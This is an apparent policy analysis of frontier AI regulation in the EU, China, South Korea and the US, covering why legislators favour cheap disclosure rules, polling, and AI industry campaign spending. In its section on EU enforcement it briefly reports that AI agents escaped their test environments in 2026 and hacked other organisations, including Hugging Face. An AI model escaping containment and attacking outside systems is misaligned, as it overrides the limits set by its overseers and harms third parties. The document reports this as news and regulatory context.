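The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems used in sensitive settings and for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, have further duties. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), they must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware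 against attack, and evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download does not exempt its developer from these further duties.

The EU AI Act's duty to reduce risk goes beyond SB 53, under which a developer must follow whatever framework it writes for itself. But the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed. Meta refused in 2025, though the Act still applies to it.

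Independent experts wrote three drafts of the Code between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. The first two drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft made that assessment optional and kept four risks compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also asked for outside assessments of a model's systemic risks before release. The final Code asks only for outside evaluations of the model, and excuses a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator or whose model closely resembles one already shown to be safe.

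The drafters made concessions, but they still ended up requiring more than California did. Signatories must report a theft of model weights within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. They also promise not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. That promise resembles the release ban that New York dropped, except that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

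The larger retreat came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of these rules had been due on 2 August 2026, so EU lawmakers rushed the package into force before then.

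The official reason was that late technical standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance harder than expected (European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). This is a fair reason for a delay, since a company can hardly follow an unfinished standard, but it does not explain all of the cuts. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, and now need only take measures to support their learning. That duty did not depend on the late standards, and lawmakers softened it partly because of the burden on smaller businesses.

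The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized firms and narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. It moved AI in machinery out of the full high-risk regime, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules. Those requirements should apply by August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

The same package banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban also covers a general-purpose image generator if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and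 lacks adequate safeguards. Some companies must therefore spend money on filters or leave the market. European lawmakers were evidently willing to ban a product while they were reducing paperwork, though "nudification" apps, unlike frontier models, have few respectable defenders.

### The first months of EU enforcement

The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against frontier developers. Their duties had applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

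The Commission's AI Office used its powers within a month. It asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release, and asked more than 30 other companies why they had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates these requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

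During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission asked both developers for details in October and plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that officially the Commission had only sent questions and was still assessing the replies in early December. It had not announced a fine against either company.

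The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts doubt the Act reaches that far. If the experts are right, the EU's broader law has much the same gap as the American ones.

The incidents seem to have injured nobody, so the loss-of-control provisions in California's law and New York's amended one would not have required a report. New York's June text might have required one, because it covered a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment that removed those words looked technical in 2025, but a few months later it may have affected whether one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 had to be reported.

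### China and South Korea

China requires checks before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has to accept the registration before the service can launch. A national standard sets a minimum of 2,000 questions for testing a model. A company can lose months if the regulator is not satisfied, which makes the requirement costly.

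Other Chinese rules require less. Since 2022, companies with influential recommendation algorithms have had to file details about them, but they can do so up to ten working days after launch. Rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's data. They do not require anyone to assess the model that produced the content.

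China's measures therefore show that a government will delay AI products, but they are much weaker evidence that governments will do so for safety in the sense used by California or New York. The tests deal largely with political content, discrimination and violations of personal or commercial rights. Chinese officials are willing to check every public chatbot because the state wants to control what people read. The measures also exempt companies that do not offer their models to the public, so a developer could train a model with dangerous capabilities and use it internally without registering.

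South Korea fits the American pattern better. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to label its output. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. As written, the law requires these developers to reduce risk, as the EU's does.

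The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, which the very large developer in the earlier example would earn in 16 seconds. The ministry can fine a developer for neglecting its risk assessment only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the failure. The government also announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Korea thus enacted a broader duty than California, but with almost no penalty at first for breaching it.

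### Which duties recur

CSIS compared nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals from the United States, the EU, an international summit and Anthropic. All nine include a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. CSIS concludes that the strictest American bills failed while those that match industry practice became law. The sample makes agreement more likely because it includes voluntary company commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote to influence legislators. However, California's and New York's bills support CSIS's conclusion.

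A wider survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), found a similar imbalance. It assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026, and most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in testing models or verifying compliance. Although incident reporting is common among places with frontier AI laws, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

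In the table, "Illinois" refers to the 2026 law that made audits compulsory there.

| Duty | Where it is law | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of powerful models | California, New York, Illinois, EU, South Korea; China mainly for content | Very common |
| Write a safety framework and publish at least part of it | California, New York, Illinois; in the EU through the voluntary Code | Common |
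| Report serious incidents | California, New York, Illinois, EU | Common among frontier AI laws |
| Label AI-generated content | China, South Korea, EU | Common outside the state frontier laws |
| Reduce risk, beyond following one's own framework | EU, South Korea | Less common |
| Pay for the regulator | New York | Rare |
| Hire an independent auditor | Illinois; dropped from bills in California and New York | Rare |
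| Pass a government check before public release | China | Rare |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None as a direct ban; EU signatories promise it by their own criteria | Vetoed in California, removed in New York |
| Be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control | None | Only in California's vetoed bill |

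## What do legislators gain from low-cost, visible rules?

California and New York both enacted publishing and reporting requirements, and both dropped provisions that could have kept a model off the market. Political scientists have several theories that might explain this, all developed by studying older subjects such as pollution, public works and federal agencies. Their explanations include pressure from companies, what voters notice, and politicians' fear of blame. None of the theories fully fits the record on AI.

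### A few companies pay and everyone benefits

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of a dozen developers $10 million and would be worth 50 cents to each of 340 million Americans. The total benefit of $170 million would exceed the total cost of $120 million, but every developer would have a reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone else would have a reason to write a letter. Even people who care about the rule can leave the lobbying to others and still benefit. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the economist George Stigler's harsher conclusion that regulation often serves the companies it covers, because they have stronger reasons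 to influence it than scattered consumers do.

On this view, developers would defeat the rules that cost them most and tolerate the cheap ones. The theory also implies that the thresholds that keep a law's total cost down have a drawback, because a dozen rich companies can easily organise against a law that covers only them. Colorado's AI Act should have been safer from such opposition, because its costs fell on thousands of ordinary employers and lenders, yet legislators cut it back too. Olson explained cases like this by noting that chambers of commerce and trade associations already exist for other reasons, so they can take up a new issue at little extra cost.

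The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought Olson's logic made such laws look harder to pass than they are. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for policies whose costs fall on a few and whose benefits spread over many. They need an entrepreneur, such as a legislator or campaigner, to rouse people who would not organise by themselves, often after a scandal. The United States passed its car safety and pollution laws this way, despite opposition from large industries.

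Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, fits Wilson's description well. But an entrepreneur may accept weak provisions to get a law passed, and may then move on while the companies stay. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026 and proposes independently verified federal safety standards. California will therefore have to enforce SB 53 without him in the legislature.

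### Credit, blame and reassurance

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew assumes that members of Congress want above all to win re-election. They therefore claim credit for benefits that voters will believe they personally delivered. They can easily do this with a new bridge, but it is hard to prove that a law prevented a disaster. The sponsor of a disclosure law can point to documents on company websites within months, while the sponsor of a testing mandate may have only a new office and its budget to show for years.

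Mayhew also observed that politicians gain from taking popular positions whether or not those positions lead to action. This helps explain why legislators announce much stricter bills than they pass. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Republicans controlled Congress and President Trump opposed a slowdown, so the bill had almost no chance of passing, but introducing it required little of its sponsors.

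The theory explains Wiener's behavior less well. A legislator who only wanted credit is unlikely to have started with SB 1047's limits on releasing dangerous models, or to have agreed to add audits to SB 53 in July 2025. Wiener seems to have wanted the costly provisions and to have given them up only when he had to.

R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. They can avoid blame by leaving decisions to someone else. Under a disclosure law, the developer writes the framework and judges the risk, so if a model then causes harm, the mistake is the developer's. If a government body had tested and approved the model, its officials would share the blame, along with the legislators who created that body.

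Weaver's theory therefore predicts that legislators will avoid giving officials the power to approve models, even where this would cost little. New York fits this prediction closely. Its new office cannot reject a model as dangerous, so no official there will have approved a model that later kills someone.

Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) gives a more cynical account, in which organised groups get real benefits from politics while the unorganised public gets reassurance. A law with an impressive title can calm people, who then stop watching, and the companies that read the details get the terms they want. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act kept its name after it lost its ban on unsafe releases, so a voter who knew only the title would see no difference.

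If Edelman is right, public demand for safety rules should fall once such a law passes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a year after California passed SB 53. Americans do not sound reassured, but this is a weak test because many of them have probably never heard of the law. A better test would compare Californians before and after the law with people in states that passed no such law.

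### Fire alarms and gentle first steps

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, tried to explain why Congress seemed to neglect its duty to supervise federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of supervision. In a "police patrol", legislators themselves inspect a sample of an agency's work for problems. With "fire alarms", they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot a violation, complain and seek a remedy. Alarms save legislators from wasting time on conduct that nobody minds, leave most of the work to other people, and let legislators take credit for helping when they respond. McCubbins and Schwartz thought relying on alarms was not neglect and could work better than patrolling.

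"Congressional Oversight Overlooked: Police Patrols versus Fire Alarms" is about government agencies, but its distinction also applies to companies. Testing every new model and auditing companies every year are patrols, or routine checks for problems. Incident reports and whistleblower protections are alarms, which help the government learn of problems that others notice. American frontier AI laws contain many more alarms than patrols, as the theory predicts.

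The theory does not explain the amendments to SB 53, which removed the audits but also weakened alarms such as whistleblower protection and reports of stolen model weights. Those alarms would have cost the state very little. Legislators who only wanted to save themselves effort would have kept them, so business opposition is a better explanation.

Alarms also depend on somebody outside the company knowing that something is wrong. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a long disagreement between scholars who assume that experts will use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so that delegating to them amounts to giving up control, and scholars who assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. The risk of being misled is greater in AI than in most of the cases they had in mind, because the developer is often both the expert and the only one who sees what happens.

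The Canadian political scientist Bruce Doern and his colleagues proposed in the 1970s and 1980s that governments try the least coercive instrument first and move to more coercive ones only if it fails. From least to most coercive, they ranked the instruments as self-regulation, persuasion, public spending, regulation and public ownership. For AI, this suggests voluntary promises first, then disclosure, then audits and perhaps eventually licences. The US federal government is still at the voluntary stage. President Trump and about twenty technology leaders agreed in 2026 on voluntary measures, including independent evaluations of models, without any new binding rules, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

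The American states fit Doern's theory less well. Legislators in California and New York began with bills that could have blocked a model's release, then retreated to weaker ones. Doern also ranked spending as gentler than regulation, so we would expect governments to pay for tests before ordering anyone to publish a framework. The UK did roughly this when it set up a public institute in 2023 to test models, but the American states went straight to regulation.

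### A decision rule with invented numbers

Much of this fits into one simple rule. A legislator backs a measure when

C + pV > O + B + R

C is the credit a legislator gets for passing the measure. p is the probability that AI will matter to voters at the next election, and V is the value of having passed the measure if it does, so pV is the expected electoral benefit. O is opposition from those who would pay, B is the political damage from finding public money, and R is the blame the legislator expects if the measure goes wrong.

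The numbers below are an illustration, not estimates. The testing mandate would have a public body test every frontier model before release.

| | Disclosure duty | Testing mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Credit (C) | 4 | 5 |
| Chance that AI matters at the next election (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Value if it does (V) | 20 | 40 |
| Expected electoral benefit (pV) | 2 | 4 |
| Opposition (O) | 2 | 8 |
| Budget cost (B) | 1 | 3 |
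| Blame (R) | 1 | 2 |
| Net | +2 | −4 |

The legislator backs disclosure, although testing would bring twice the electoral benefit. If testing were the only bill available, the legislator would vote for it once p rose above 20%, but would choose it over disclosure only if p rose above 40%.

Saving public money does not change the result. If developers paid for the testing body, as they will for New York's new office, B would fall to zero, but the mandate would still score −1. Developers would probably fight it harder, too. Opposition would have to fall from 8 to below 4 before the mandate could pass alone, and to below 2 before a legislator preferred it to disclosure.

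Legislators may choose the testing mandate instead if they fear being blamed for leaving models untested. The table counts only the blame for acting. Suppose that, after a serious incident, any legislator who leaves models untested can expect 7 points of blame. Doing nothing then scores −7, the disclosure duty scores −5 and the testing mandate still scores −4, so testing is the least bad option. Weaver's theory can thus explain both why legislators choose disclosure when there has been no recent incident and why they may abandon it after one.

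The value of p can change quickly. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, contrasts the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with the Paris summit in the same series in early 2025, where the organisers had replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the name and the US vice president said he had not come to discuss AI safety. A disclosure duty with these numbers passes at almost any value of p, but a testing mandate can pass only when public attention peaks.

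### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes across US counties in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election, so their results come from changes over time in the disaster spending each county received.

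When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, brought no detectable gain in votes, even though each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

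This finding seems discouraging for anyone who wants governments to test AI models, but voters may be overlooking spending that helps a whole community rather than prevention in particular. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness projects, even those that began and ended within one presidential term, so delay is probably not the main problem. When the researchers separated direct payments to individuals from community-wide spending, only the direct payments won votes. Clearing debris after a storm won the president's party no more votes than preparing for the next storm.

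Neither an AI disclosure law nor a testing body gives voters money, so the finding suggests that neither would win many votes. That gives a legislator a reason to choose whichever is cheaper. The finding doesn't support the idea that voters reward disclosure more because they can see it.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, give a more hopeful picture of whether voters reward prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. The researchers also described a governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, or declined to do so. Spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. It raised the share of respondents who would "definitely"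 vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

Voters have also backed prevention in referendums, which matters because a hypothetical governor is easier to support than a real tax rise. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine (82%), compared with 75% of legislature-referred general-election referendums on all subjects in a similar period.

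Both studies could be right, because everyone in the survey learned what the governor had done, while few residents of a real county hear about a grant for flood control. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation. It implies that a legislator could win votes by setting up a testing body, but only if people found out about it.

Legislators also have to know that a rule will win them votes. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators underestimate voters' support for preparedness and are less willing to fund it than relief. In the decision rule, these legislators set V too low. If they make the same mistake about AI, they will choose cheap rules even where voters would reward costly ones.

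Legislators may underestimate how strongly voters favour AI safety over innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favour safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Legislators mostly come from this group and spend much of their time with it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study did not survey legislators. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI, using votes and public statements, and found the two parties' averages close on safety. But these ratings don't measure what members think voters want.

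### Does support for AI safety survive a stated cost?

Large majorities want AI safety rules when pollsters don't mention the cost. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. The group has an interest in such results, but other pollsters find much the same. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 80% of registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

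Support also holds up when pollsters mention that rules could slow AI development. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. For most people this isn't a sacrifice, because they already want slower development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that most Americans hold this view, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the share as 64%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful AI and another 30% wanted to pause it, according to El Balad.

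More people mind losing ground to China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if it might fall behind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate, and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most people want to slow AI down but also want the United States to develop it faster than China.

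None of these pollsters asked whether people would pay for safety requirements. Gilens and colleagues included higher taxes and cuts to other programmes in their question, and a survey on public testing of AI models could do the same. A January 2025 poll, reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, gives a small hint of what such a survey might find. In that poll, 73% backed safety requirements together with approval by a government board before release, but only 56% of the same sample backed having Congress authorise the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. People may prefer giving orders to companies over funding an agency, or they may not have heard of the institute, since many were unsure.

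The 73% figure counts against the idea that legislators follow the polls. Approval before release would cost more than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, yet Republicans and Democrats supported it equally. But the poll question combined it with ordinary safety measures, so it is hard to tell which part people liked.

Support might weaken in a real campaign, where opponents with money could advertise arguments that many people find convincing. In 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about requiring AI systems to pass a government test before they help with important decisions, such as those in hiring and healthcare. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against this convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. That doesn't mean they changed their minds, and the researchers concluded that people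 were still more wary of unconstrained AI than of government regulation.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg tested which features of a rule matter to people by showing 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave control to government or to technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first. Whether government or companies had control made about a quarter as much difference.

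This is probably the best evidence that low-cost rules make political sense. If people care much more about whether a rule is meant for safety than about who applies it, a legislator can satisfy most of the demand with a law that has companies write their own frameworks. However, the proposals did not concern frontier models, and Americans did prefer government control.

### How much AI mattered in November 2026

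Measures of how much AI mattered to voters in the midterm elections differ widely. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

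Differences between the questions probably explain most of the gap. A voter can call several issues "major" when a pollster names them one at a time, and still choose the cost of living when asked what decided the vote. Buchanan's respondents also listed AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries Democrats should crack down on. They wanted action on AI, but few had voted because of it. In the decision rule, this means V is high and p is low, which is when a disclosure duty does best.

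Opposition to data centers is also a poor measure of concern about dangerous models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the NBC question as covering both AI and data centers, and think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. The mandate on data centers is clear enough, since voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting their construction, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In its authors' August survey, 1,000 adults were asked to explain their views, and 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

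Olson's theory explains the difference quite well. A data center's noise and water use affect the people who live nearby, so they have strong reasons to organise, and they beat a very rich industry almost everywhere. The risks of a dangerous model are spread over everyone, so no particular group has the same reason to organise.

Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. The figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, because if most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too. It would still frighten members who support the industry.

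Members may react to these numbers even if they misread them, because the decision rule depends on what they believe. Within weeks of the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal safety bill, to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Passing Trahan's audit requirements would be better evidence that p has risen, because joining a caucus or drafting a bill commits members to little.

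### What would tell the theories apart

Olson and Weaver predict many of the same votes, because costly rules usually both burden companies and make officials responsible. Their predictions differ for rules that do only one of these. Compulsory private audits cost developers money but require no official to approve anything. A quick government check at public expense would cost developers little but make an official responsible for the result. Olson's theory predicts that the check passes more easily than the audits, and Weaver's predicts the opposite.

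The record so far only partly supports Weaver's account of blame avoidance. Illinois's compulsory private audits and New York's regulator without a veto both fit it. But legislators in California and New York dropped audits and limits on dangerous releases, even though these would have exposed officials to little blame. Company opposition seems to explain better than fear of blame which provisions were dropped, though fear of blame may explain the form of those that survived.

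An experiment could test whether legislators misjudge what their voters want. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen state legislators in New Mexico poll results from their own districts on a spending proposal, and those legislators then voted more in line with local opinion. Researchers could give legislators similar polls on audits or public testing, preferably with the tax cost included. If the briefed legislators became more willing to back costly measures, mistaken beliefs would be part of the explanation, and if they didn't, company pressure or fear of blame would look more important.

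Sincere belief is harder to rule out, because a legislator who thinks modest rules are right while the evidence on AI risk is thin will vote the same way as one who wants easy political credit. The two should behave differently once the evidence improves. After the AI agents' escapes in the summer of 2026, the sincere legislator has a reason to ask for stronger incident reporting even if no voter is paying attention.

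## How do AI companies affect which requirements pass?

Company opposition explains much of what California and New York removed from their bills. Companies also advise legislators who know less about AI than they do, pay for campaigns on both sides, and sometimes endorse or write bills. In October 2026, Politico published a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Some of the angriest criticism came from people who want AI regulation.

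### Expertise, threats and China

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI systems are so complex that lawmakers have to rely on the industry's expertise when they write rules. Companies now offer legislators whole frameworks. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in the same week of June 2026 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The blueprint would make government testing compulsory but would not let the tester block a release. A legislator who starts from that text and wants testers to have that power has to add it and then defend the addition against OpenAI.

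Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Eight days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and within two days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. A developer could escape such a law only by giving up its Californian customers, so the threat was not very credible, though a small country would have more reason to worry about one.

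The argument that the US must beat China in AI turns a burden on a few companies into a harm to the whole nation. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Trump officials who see private AI development as critical to national security. The argument is much stronger against a rule that delays a model than against one that makes a company publish a document, because publishing a document would not make the US fall behind. It therefore gives legislators a respectable reason to drop the costly provisions and keep the cheap ones. It seems to have worked poorly on voters in 2026. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), a Republican technology lobbyist says that "Beat China" did not resonate where it needed to.

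### Campaign money in 2026

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that its fundraising arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

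The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

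The win rates mean little because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. It took a risk in South Carolina, where its Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Public First also lost an expensive race when Bores was defeated with almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

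Both networks concentrated on primaries, where few people vote and an unknown candidate gains more from advertising. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's figures. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to the Bores race. (That is a little less than the $23 million in the table, which rests partly on Public First's own figures.)

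Spending so much on one seat makes sense if the aim is to frighten other legislators. A state legislator who sees the sponsor of the RAISE Act lose may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and Leading the Future then wins without spending more. But the warning also led to setbacks. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political groups. Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

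It is also unclear how far the winners will support their backers' positions. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network supported both men. McAdams has since called for federal guardrails on AI. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

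Even so, the same amount of money probably buys more for the side that wants to stop a bill. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can block a bill. Opponents can also offer to let a bill through if its sponsors remove the provisions they dislike most. These advantages would favour low-cost requirements even if the two networks had equal budgets and equally good candidates.

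AI companies continue lobbying after the votes are counted. Anthropic spent more lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

### What an endorsement reveals about cost

A company knows its own costs better than outsiders do, so its support for a rule is evidence that the rule is cheap for it. Anthropic backed SB 53, saying the bill formalised what the company already did. It later said the law preserves developers' flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

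However, a company compares a bill with what it expects to get otherwise. It will support a bill when

K < qS + G

K is what the bill would cost the company. S is the cost of a stricter law, and q is the probability that the stricter law passes if this bill fails. G is whatever the company gains because its rivals must also comply or because its reputation improves. (This assumes that passing the mild bill rules out the stricter one.)

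Suppose a bill would cost a company $5 million a year and a stricter law would cost it $200 million. If the company gives the stricter law a 10% chance, qS is $20 million and the company should endorse the mild bill even if G is zero. If the chance falls to 1%, qS is $2 million and, with G still zero, the company should oppose the same bill. An endorsement therefore doesn't prove that a rule costs nothing, since the company may be worried about a stricter one. That worry would help explain why developers offered Congress more proposals in 2026 than when regulation looked unlikely.

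A legislator also can't tell from the endorsement how much the rule would cost a rival with weaker safety practices, which might find the same duties a real burden, or whether the rule makes anyone safer. Some cheap rules are very effective, and a company that already follows one has good reason to support it.

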